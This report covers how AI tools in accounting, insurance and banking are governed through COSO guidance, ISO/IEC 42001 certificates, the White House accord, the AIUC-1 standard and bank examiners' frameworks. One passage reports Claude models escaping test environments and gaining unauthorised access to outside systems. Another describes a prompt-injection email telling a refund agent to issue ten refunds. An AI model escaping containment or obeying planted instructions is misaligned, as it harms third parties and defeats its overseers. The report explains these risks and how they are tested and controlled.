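Reconciling accounts means checking that two sets of records agree. A manufacturing group whose subsidiaries sell parts to one another might use an AI tool to compare each sale in one subsidiary's books with the matching purchase in another's. The tool gives each match a confidence score, posts those that score above 95 per cent directly to the accounts, and sends the rest to an accountant.

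COSO lists "threshold creep" as a risk, along with misclassified transactions, unnoticed exceptions and conflicts of duty between the people who configure a tool and those who review it. Threshold creep can happen when 3,000 items are waiting for review at the end of a busy month and a manager lowers the matching threshold to 85 per cent to clear them. Some of the newly posted matches are then wrong.

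COSO's main control is to lock the limit, so that changing it requires approval from several people. Staff should then log the change, sample the tool's matches afterwards and watch for changes in how the model behaves. The evidence is the register of limits, with the approvals and samples attached to it. An auditor who finds that the limit changed on 30 June can ask who approved it and what the sample showed. If there is no record, the control has failed, even if every match was correct.

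The table covers the tool's other risks using the same reasoning. The controls come from COSO's guidance, and the last column shows how an auditor could use the records.

| Risk | Control | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| The person who sets up the tool also approves its work | Different people configure the tool and review its output | Whether the system's access records match the company's list of permissions |
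| The tool posts wrong matches with high scores | Staff periodically repeat some reconciliations by hand | The repeated work, and how often staff later reverse the tool's entries |
| Doubtful items wait unread in the queue | Managers watch the number of items and how long they have waited | The age of items at month end, and the reasons staff gave for overriding the tool |
| The supplier updates the model | The company checks the tool's results after the change | The record of model versions, and test results from before and after the update |

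How much evidence the company needs depends on whether it relies on the tool. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on an AI system when its managers depend on the system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. If the group's accountant approves postings after looking only at what the tool produced, the company is relying on the tool and should keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and record how it resolved exceptions. If the accountant repeats the matching for all items or a sample and documents the review, the company can keep less.

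The group, rather than COSO or the auditor, decides that 95 per cent is the right limit. COSO asks for a "validated" limit, so the group must show how it arrived at the figure, and another company could justify 80 per cent for small sums. The confidence score is the tool's own estimate, and KPMG points out that such outputs also need validation, for example by running the tool on transactions whose correct matches are already known. A tool that is right 99 times in 100 will still make mistakes in any large sample, so a simple pass or fail is a poor measure. COSO expects organisations to use agreed tolerances instead, for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other qualities.

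A reconciliation tool cannot find a missing expense by matching entries, because there is no entry to match. In one COSO case, an accounting team's AI system estimated expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system stopped recording the monthly cost. Staff found the omission through an older control, a month-end comparison of actual and expected figures. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns.

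### Do auditors use COSO's AI guidance?

The 2026 text may only help companies apply the 2013 framework, as KPMG warns, and auditors may still refer to it, as EisnerAmper forecasts. A text that did not go through COSO's formal process would probably not count by itself as a recognised framework under the SEC's rule. But an auditor testing a company against Principle 11 has to decide what that principle requires of a language model, and COSO's own interpretation is an obvious place to look.

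The wording of the guidance encourages this use. COSO presents its examples as illustrative, but also refers to "minimum control expectations" and invites readers to compare their controls with "baseline expectations". An auditor could reasonably treat the examples as a checklist, despite KPMG's warning. The appendix, however, was not edited with the care a checklist needs. Its profile for tools that work with people through chat has the heading for tools that summarise information.

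Some early signs suggest that auditors are taking up COSO's guidance. COSO names external auditors among the intended readers. Jason Guthrie, one of the five writers, leads the development of digital audit methods for the accounting firm EY in the Americas, although he wrote in a personal capacity. KPMG recommends the guidance to its clients alongside its own 2024 guide to AI in financial reporting, and adds that when a company has to fix an AI tool, it should ask whether the fault also reveals a weakness in its controls.

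These signs show that audit firms helped write the guidance and now explain it to clients, but not that any auditor has faulted a company for departing from it. Outsiders will find that hard to establish because audit files are confidential, and a company's annual report names the 2013 framework whether or not the auditor also consulted the 2026 text. Most American companies close their books in December, so auditors will not finish the first full-year audits since the 2026 text was published until early 2027.

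### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Auditors use COSO's framework when they examine companies' accounts, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, when companies buy certification to show customers. Commercial certification bodies, not ISO or IEC, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies inspect the certifiers. The main accreditation bodies are the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service in Britain. They check that a certifier is competent and impartial, using an international standard for all certifiers of management systems and, since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for those that audit AI management. In most countries a firm without accreditation can still sell certificates, so a careful customer checks who accredited the certifier.

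The certifier usually works in two stages. It first reads the company's policies and plans to see whether the company is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to find out whether employees follow those policies and plans. The company has to correct any serious failures before it receives a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter visits during that period and a full audit at the end.

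The company itself chooses much of what the certifier tests. It decides which products and departments the certificate covers, so a bank could get a certificate that covers its customer-service chatbot but not its loan model. The company also assesses how its AI systems could affect people, goes through the 38 controls in an annex to the standard, and records which ones apply and why it left out the others. If the bank's certificate does cover the loan model, the auditor will check that the bank set an error limit, measured errors and acted when they exceeded the limit, but the bank chooses the limit itself.

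A customer should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the company left out. Even a certificate with a wide scope does not establish how a particular model behaves, and a supplier can change the model the day after the audit. Auditors would check on visits in later years whether the company noticed and dealt with the change.

### Hiring auditors before writing the criteria

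COSO's framework was ten years old when the law first required auditors to test against a framework of this kind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence reverses that order. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary commitment for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

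The two-page accord describes four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else.

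Large companies already supervise their accounts in much this way, with managers' controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. The accord borrowed this structure, but not the criteria that financial auditors test against, their licensing, or the independence rules that others enforce. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, bars an audit firm from keeping the books of a public company it audits, and the PCAOB inspects audit firms' work.

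On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed deadlines. They will form the internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

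The auditors' task is also unclear. In September, they were to assess whether the controls work. The White House statement in December refers to plans to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If this means the auditor would monitor too, it conflicts with ordinary accounting practice, which makes managers responsible for ongoing monitoring. An accountant who took on that job for an audit client would be reviewing their own work.

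Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate controls it helped the developer design. The firm might also agree to a narrow scope, leave out major risks and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' work.

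Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably bring it business and exclude some of its cheaper rivals. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) is open about this interest and argues that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut. This interest does not make the objection wrong, since anyone can see that the accord lacks definitions.

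Anthropic's ISO certificate, obtained in January 2025, shows how much the missing definitions could matter. According to Mascellino, the company has since reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta have reported similar incidents, which the accord's first layer is partly meant to prevent. A company can keep its certificate after such incidents if it investigates and corrects them. Nothing in the accord clearly prevents a company from presenting its existing ISO certifier as its external auditor, even though the certifier's usual work would reveal little about whether a model might break out of a test.

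Legislators have met the same difficulty. An Illinois law requires an audit of AI developers, but the Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) complains that the profession the law describes does not exist. Better definitions would not solve everything. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them, whereas accountants could rely on COSO's first framework for more than twenty years. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most serious risks and protect AI companies more than the public. A favourable report on a narrow scope, for example, could give a developer something to show a regulator or a court after an accident.

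Someone will have to supply the auditors' criteria. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so their text could easily be the first available, and the first text tends to last. One of COSO's sponsors likewise represents financial executives, whose work auditors would examine. But the SEC accepted only a framework that outsiders had been able to comment on, and the accord sets no such condition. The criteria could also come from outside the six companies. Desai welcomes a joint offering in which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants pairs its reports on security controls with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents.

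## How do insurers use guidance, and when do they write their own?

Insurers can usually borrow a benchmark from the client's profession. When none exists, or none is specific enough, they sometimes write their own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, began as a business for insuring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help.

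### Where an insurer can give a text force

Suppose an engineering consultancy uses an AI tool to check drawings. It buys professional indemnity insurance because many clients won't hire an uninsured engineer. Because the firm needs the cover, it has to accept terms that some insurer will offer, even though no insurer can order it to follow guidance on AI.

Guidance can first matter on the application form, where an insurer might take a question from professional guidance, such as whether a qualified engineer reviews everything a consultancy's AI tool produces. In the United Kingdom, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to present its risks fairly. If the consultancy carelessly says yes when engineers review only some of the output, the insurer's remedy depends on what it would have done had it known. If it charged £20,000 but would have charged £25,000, it may pay only 80 per cent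 of a claim. If it would have refused the business, it may cancel the policy from the start and return the premium.

American insurers have used application forms this way for cybersecurity. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated on its application that staff needed a second proof of identity to log in remotely. Travelers said the manufacturer used this check only for its firewall, and it soon agreed to the cancellation. Security guidance had recommended the check for years without requiring anyone to adopt it.

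Until insurers have enough claims to compare careful clients with careless ones, they can influence clients more through conditions of cover than through price. An insurer can make the engineer's review a term of the policy, though under the 2015 act it cannot refuse a claim because the client broke that term if the breach could not have made the loss more likely. A policy can also make the client's answers on the application form into conditions. In 2015 the insurer Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, to recover $4.125 million it had paid towards a settlement over leaked patient records. The policy excluded losses from failing to keep up the security measures that the hospitals had listed in their application. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the exclusion applied, because the policy required mediation first.

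Under an exclusion for every use of AI, a firm that followed all the guidance has no more cover than one that ignored it. When a client sues, the insurer usually appoints the defence lawyers and decides whether to settle. Those lawyers will want the records that firms should keep under the guidance, and the insurer may be more inclined to settle if the firm doesn't have them.

### Boiler insurers and the ASME code

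Steam boiler insurance shows how far these powers can go. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The following year, a group of Connecticut men who had been studying the causes of explosions founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. They borrowed the idea from an association in Manchester whose engineers inspected members' boilers.

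Factory owners who bought a policy also had to accept inspections. Hartford's inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and the company could suspend cover until the owner made repairs. It often spent more of its premiums on inspection than on claims. It also wrote specifications for new boilers, which buyers could give to manufacturers. Most states had no boiler rules, so the insurer's requirements were the baseline for insured factories.

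Uninsured owners could ignore insurers' boiler rules. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and another shoe factory in the state had an explosion the next year. In 1907 the legislature created a Board of Boiler Rules, with seats for boiler users, manufacturers, insurers and operating engineers. It let insurers' inspections replace the state's. Ohio then wrote its own rules, and manufacturers risked having to build a different boiler for each state.

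In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a uniform boiler code. Its seven members were two boiler manufacturers, two engineering professors, a consulting engineer, a materials manufacturer and an engineer from a boiler insurer. ASME issued the code in 1915, and states gradually made it law by incorporating it by reference. A manufacturer still needs an authorised inspector's approval before stamping a boiler with ASME's mark, and the inspector often works for an insurance company.

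Boiler explosions became much rarer in the following decades, partly because of the insurers' work and partly because steel and welding improved and electric motors replaced steam engines in many factories. The insurers had written their own requirements when nobody else had, and they accepted a shared code once competing rules became a burden, but they continued to inspect boilers themselves.

### AIUC-1, an insurer's standard for AI agents

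AIUC is trying to do something similar for AI agents, but it wrote the standard before it had much insurance business. The San Francisco company announced itself in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). It argues that companies hesitate to use agents because they do not know which to trust or who will be responsible for a mistake (Insurance Journal, 2025).

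The company developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure computing, and MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. KPMG, whose American firm has had one of its own AI capabilities certified, names all three. Sensiba, an audit firm that AIUC has provisionally accredited, adds Stanford's trustworthy AI lab. The role of the standard's consortium of corporate security chiefs is less clear. In an announcement by Schellman, Desai described the standard as the work of more than 60 of them, while Sensiba says only that a consortium of over 250 backs it.

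AIUC-1 contains more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A retailer's customer-service agent that can issue refunds illustrates most of these areas. Someone might send it an email containing hidden instructions to refund ten other orders, a trick called prompt injection, so testers send many such emails and record how often the agent follows the instructions. They also check whether it invents a refund policy or reveals another customer's address. For accountability, an auditor checks that a named person is responsible for the agent and that there is a plan for when it fails. The society controls are meant to stop people from using an agent for cyberattacks and similar harms.

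Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, an article by a manager at Schellman, and has four steps:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies and technical safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company to close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic test cases.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

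According to Sensiba, auditors also review production code, configuration and logs, and their report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a software supplier's guide, adds that AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. AIUC also reviews the standard's text every quarter, and a January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

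The certificate leads to cover because insurers can use the test results in place of a claims history. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents for customer support and sales, was the first company to take out a policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and the policy can cover losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs did not announce the policy's premium, its limit or the number of tests the agents failed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the results affected the price.

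Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, raises a more basic problem in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit it directly.

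How reassuring that is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. A company that arranges policies for other insurers loses less from a bad certificate than the insurer that pays the claim. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, says in the ElevenLabs announcement that "leading insurers" are offering cover to companies with the certificate, which suggests that other insurers carry at least some of the risk. AIUC also has a conflict of interest in the second step of the process, because it helps clients fix their safeguards before it tests them. Desai fears a similar conflict under the White House accord. A separate auditor makes the final decision, but it relies partly on AIUC's test results and needs AIUC's accreditation to do the work.

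Zeltser also found that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which system to submit, and that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. He advises buyers to ask which model version, tools and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

### The accountants' arrangement with AIUC

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) agreed to offer AIUC-1 alongside its SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, over matters such as privacy and the availability of the service. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but American companies routinely ask software suppliers for one before signing a contract, so it is a de facto standard. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026)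 reports that the partners describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

For the retailer's refund agent, the SOC 2 examination could show who may change the agent's settings and whether the supplier reviews that access. It would not normally show whether the agent obeys a malicious email, which AIUC-1 tests. Desai writes that the joint offering includes quarterly retesting. Her firm, Schellman, was the first auditor AIUC authorised, so it stands to gain if the offering succeeds.

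The arrangement should help AIUC-1 spread, since buyers already know how to ask for a SOC 2 report. It also brings in accountants, who must follow their profession's independence rules and have their work reviewed. Those rules do not bind AIUC, which still owns the standard and has an interest in selling insurance.

Other organisations are also making the certificate easier to sell. Since June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has let certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud providers, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Most of this support comes from auditors and security organisations. The ElevenLabs policy shows that at least one insurer uses the certificate, but it does not show that insurers in general require it.

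### Wordings that exclude AI

Many insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. Verisk, an American data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts model policy forms and is unrelated to the International Organization for Standardization. Many American insurers base their business policies on these forms, so they can add one of Verisk's AI exclusions without writing any text, once they have dealt with the state regulator.

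Verisk issued three generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, with a January 2026 edition date. This insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or, for example, libels them. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can create content or responses. That would include an ordinary chatbot.

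| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is involved | A claim it might exclude |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot gives wrong advice about a heater, and a fire follows |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work | A staircase built to an AI-generated design collapses |

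General liability policies often don't cover professional mistakes anyway, so these forms matter less to accountants, engineers and surveyors than exclusions in their indemnity policies. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering professional errors, directors' liability and the liability of people who manage other people's money. Hopkins (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, presented a similar text in *AI and Policy Wordings* to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London. The wording applies to claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", so the engineering consultancy could lose cover because of a subcontractor's software.

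The same text excludes claims that a firm had inadequate AI policies or training, or failed to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Most professional guidance exists to prevent these failures. Following the guidance would make a claim less likely, but it would not restore the excluded cover. A surveying firm would have a further difficulty, because RICS requires it to tell clients about its insurance cover for AI.

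The Lloyd's Market Association's (LMA) model clauses are not binding in themselves. A notice in its *Casualty Clash Excess of Loss Reinsurance Agreement Language Published* (2026) calls them "purely illustrative" and leaves the parties free to agree other terms. But some older clauses may already affect cover for AI. In a review of its model cyber clauses, the LMA treated AI as a kind of software and so as part of a "computer system". An exclusion for losses from computer systems could therefore remove cover for an AI error without mentioning AI. Other traditional policies may cover an AI loss because nobody thought to exclude it.

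The number of insurers using the new exclusions is unknown. In July 2026 Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the three forms, told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, had seen more insurers file the forms with state regulators. A filing lets an insurer use a form, but does not show that any customer's policy includes it. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026), written by lawyers who act for policyholders, reported that AI exclusions were becoming more common but gave no count.

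McMullin expects insurers to rapidly adopt some version of an AI exclusion in most types of policy. She also says they might not, because customers may choose a rival whose policy covers AI, and some insurers may see a chance to charge extra for the risk. No leading case has yet shown how judges will interpret the exclusions. Lam defends them by arguing that an insurer unable to exclude a new risk might refuse the customer altogether. That argument is plausible for a factory that uses a chatbot on its website, but a policy with the exclusion is much less helpful to a consultancy whose engineers use AI every day.

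### What professional indemnity insurers ask

The LMA surveyed its members on AI losses in mid-2025. One scenario concerned a professional whose client suffers a loss because AI produced wrong advice. Of those who answered, 58 per cent thought such a loss might reach the policy's full limit, yet 89 per cent considered the risk management of insurers' clients adequate. No scenario received more than 19 answers, so the 89 per cent represents at most 17 people. Respondents were also relying on opinion, because insurers collected little data on their clients' use of AI and often could not tell whether a client used it.

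Hopkins suggested questions that would fill this gap. An insurer could ask who checks the AI's output and what qualifications they have, what training staff receive, and whether clients have agreed to the firm entering their confidential data into the system. It could also ask whether the system is open or closed to outsiders, how contracts divide the risk, and how the firm protects the system from attack. Several of these points also appear in the UK taskforce's examples of negligence and in professional guidance. An insurer that adopted the questions would give all its applicants a reason to follow that guidance, even those whose profession has issued none.

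These were a lawyer's proposals in April 2026, and they do not establish what insurers ask on their forms. Browne Jacobson likewise advises professional indemnity insurers to consider how much AI risk they want and whether their wording protects them, but this is a recommendation, not a report of current practice. Some existing practice may favour firms that keep people in charge. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers commenting on an LMA report, write that an underwriter may cover an employee's failure to notice a language model's error, but not a fault in the firm's own systems. If insurers apply that distinction to claims, a rule that an engineer must check the tool's output could affect who pays as well as how many errors get through.

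There is no evidence that following AI guidance lowers a firm's premium. The LMA found too little claims data to measure AI's contribution to losses, let alone to compare firms that follow guidance with firms that do not. The best-known link between a professional standard and cheaper insurance comes from patient monitoring during anaesthesia, where insurers had years of malpractice claims to examine. To justify a discount for AI the same way, insurers would first have to record, for each claim, whether AI was involved and what checks the firm had made.

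## What took the place of official rules on generative AI in US banking?

Bank examiners, who work for federal and state regulators, can read a bank's files, question its staff and return later to check for changes, whereas insurers mostly rely on what a client writes on a form. Banks therefore take seriously any text that examiners read, even if it isn't binding. SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, was the main text on models from 2011 until April 2026.

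### How SR 11-7 gained force

The letter dealt with model risk, the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff use a sound model for the wrong purpose. The regulators asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, document how it built them, and have people who did not build them check the work. The regulators used the term "effective challenge" for checks by people with enough expertise to find mistakes and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected.

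For a loan model, a checker would ask why the developers had chosen its variables and data, monitor whether applicants had changed since launch, and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Banks were also supposed to review every model at least once a year.

The regulators wrote "should" almost throughout the guidance. But an examiner who found a loan model that nobody had checked could issue a "matter requiring attention", a written criticism that the bank's board must answer with a plan to correct the problem. Criticisms that stay open can lower the bank's confidential supervisory rating, and a poor rating can stop it from buying another bank. Checking the model usually cost a bank less than disputing the criticism. A footnote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that in 2025 the OCC told small banks not to read the guidance as requiring an annual check, which suggests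 that some had.

Under a regulation the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners may not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow guidance, but they may cite guidance as an example of safe practice. So an examiner could still write that lending based on an unchecked model was unsafe, and cite SR 11-7 as an example of what a careful bank would do.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 letter was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act lets Congress overturn agencies' rules, and its definition of a rule includes many general statements of policy. Under that interpretation, the Federal Reserve should have sent the letter to Congress, but the letter was no more binding on banks than before.

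### The gap that opened in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps independent checks, monitoring and effective challenge, but leaves more to each bank's judgment. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

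Another footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents ("agentic AI") because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers conventional machine learning. Suppose the mid-sized bank from the start of this report scores loan applicants with a statistical model and answers customers' questions with a chatbot built on a supplier's language model. The principles of SR 26-2 apply to the loan model, although the bank may fall below the $30 billion mark. For the chatbot, the agencies say only, in one sentence, that the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

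The agencies also promised to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, an article by the software vendor CIMCON, pointed out that they had published no timeline. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026.

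Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators had signalled that generative AI was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. He argues that banks still have to face the risks. That is also the legal position, since a bank is just as liable for misleading a customer through a chatbot as it is for doing so by letter.

### What the industry had already written

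Banks that wanted more guidance than a footnote could turn to their own industry. On 19 February, two months before the agencies revised their guidance, the Treasury announced the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. According to Sia Partners (2026), a consultancy, 108 institutions helped to develop it.

The U.S. Treasury released an AI lexicon the same day so that a bank's lawyers, engineers and regulators would use terms the same way. In the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, senior official Derek Theurer said that carrying out the president's AI plan required "practical resources that institutions can use".

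The framework consists of a questionnaire, the table of 230 control objectives, a user guide, and a reference document with examples of controls and evidence that they work. A control objective is a result the bank should achieve, such as knowing which AI tools its staff use, and the bank chooses the control that achieves it.

The questionnaire places a bank at one of four stages of AI adoption, from initial to embedded, and more objectives apply at each stage. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* works through it for an example bank with two tools, a chatbot and a company-wide ChatGPT subscription. The bank has to list its AI tools before answering. The chatbot is easy to describe because somebody bought it and is responsible for it. ChatGPT is harder because employees might use it to summarise loan applications, help with compliance reports or draft messages to clients, and the bank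 may have no record of which. Each use involves different data and risks. The bank then answers questions on six subjects, including the tool's effect on the business and how the bank governs it.

Most small banks will have a short list at first. In Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*, Brendt Lauck, a risk adviser at the accounting firm Eide Bailly, describes community banks as "just getting their feet wet" with tools that summarise emails and draft documents. As they use more AI, he expects them to need stronger controls, including checks for bias and model drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour that can lead it to invent answers.

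### From an objective to proof

Drift is a good example for tracing an objective through to evidence. Suppose the objective is for the bank to know whether its chatbot's answers stay accurate after launch.

The bank first has to decide which wrong answers matter. Under federal rules, a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft is normally liable for at most $50 of the thief's spending. One who waits longer can lose up to $500. A chatbot that tells customers they have 60 days to report the theft could cost each of them up to $450 more, while a wrong answer about a branch's opening hours might only waste a trip.

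The bank's compliance staff then write 300 questions with agreed answers. They run the questions through the chatbot every week and whenever the supplier changes the model. At least 97 per cent of all answers must be right, and none about theft and fraud may be wrong. If the chatbot fails either requirement, a named manager switches it off for those topics and sends the customers to staff.

To prove that this happens, the bank keeps:

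- the question set, with the date and the name of whoever approved the answers;
- each week's results, with the version of the model that produced them;
- for any week in which the chatbot broke a limit, the time the manager switched it off;
- a list of the customers who received wrong answers, and what the bank did for them.

An internal auditor can choose five weeks at random, repeat the questions and check that the manager acted.

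The bank sets its own limits, as under COSO's guidance, and here it also wrote the test questions. Its staff will tend to write tidy questions, whereas a customer may type "card gone since weds what now". The bank could therefore meet the objective with a test that its chatbot passes easily. Under a careful reading of the framework, auditors should ask how the bank chose the questions, but when rushed they may only check how many it used.

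### What examiners have been asking

Examiners began asking banks about AI well before they had published guidance to work from. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 Reuters report that AI was coming up in routine examinations. Regulators wanted to know how banks used advanced models, what limits they placed on them and how they monitored them (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). By October the scrutiny had increased, according to six people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). The council that writes handbooks for federal examiners had not issued one on AI (Cain, *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*).

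State regulators were the first to publish a text, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released an AI framework for state examiners on 16 September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. The four largest are national banks and answer to the OCC. The framework also covers state-licensed companies that are not banks, such as mortgage lenders. In November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described states as making AI part of routine supervision and telling firms how they are expected to document their use of it.

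The OCC's framework of 4 November deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text. Examiners are to focus more on what could happen if a system fails than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may deserve closer attention than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, examiners may look at rare failures that could do serious harm as well as at average performance. An examiner who read the chatbot's test records could reasonably ask why only five of the 300 questions were about stolen cards.

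The framework also distinguishes two ways of keeping people involved. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and can step in. Few banks could afford the staff to approve every chatbot reply, so a chatbot would need a person on the loop with the authority to switch it off. An agent that moves customers' money may need a person to approve each payment above a certain size.

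The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many will probably do so anyway. Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank that can read the examiner's questions in advance also has good reason to prepare answers. By the end of 2026, then, the detailed text on generative AI written for banks came from the industry, while the detailed official texts were written for examiners.

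### Has the industry's framework become a baseline?

Sia Partners calls the framework "the de facto governance standard" and predicts that it will become a benchmark for examinations by 2028. The law firm ZwillGen, in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), describes it as "soft law" and expects it to become an important reference in examinations, internal audits, supplier oversight and contract negotiations, even if no regulator formally adopts it. Both firms advise banks on AI rules. Sia's prediction implies that examiners do not yet use the framework as a benchmark.

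There is little public evidence that the industry's framework is used. In the executive summary of its November framework, the OCC cites its own guidance on models, a federal statute and an executive order, but not the industry's framework. The OCC framework's sixteen components are also organized differently from the four NIST functions that the Cyber Risk Institute kept. There is no public example of an examiner, an auditor or a customer faulting a bank for departing from the 230 objectives. Such cases could exist without outsiders knowing, because examination findings are confidential and contracts between banks and their AI suppliers are private.

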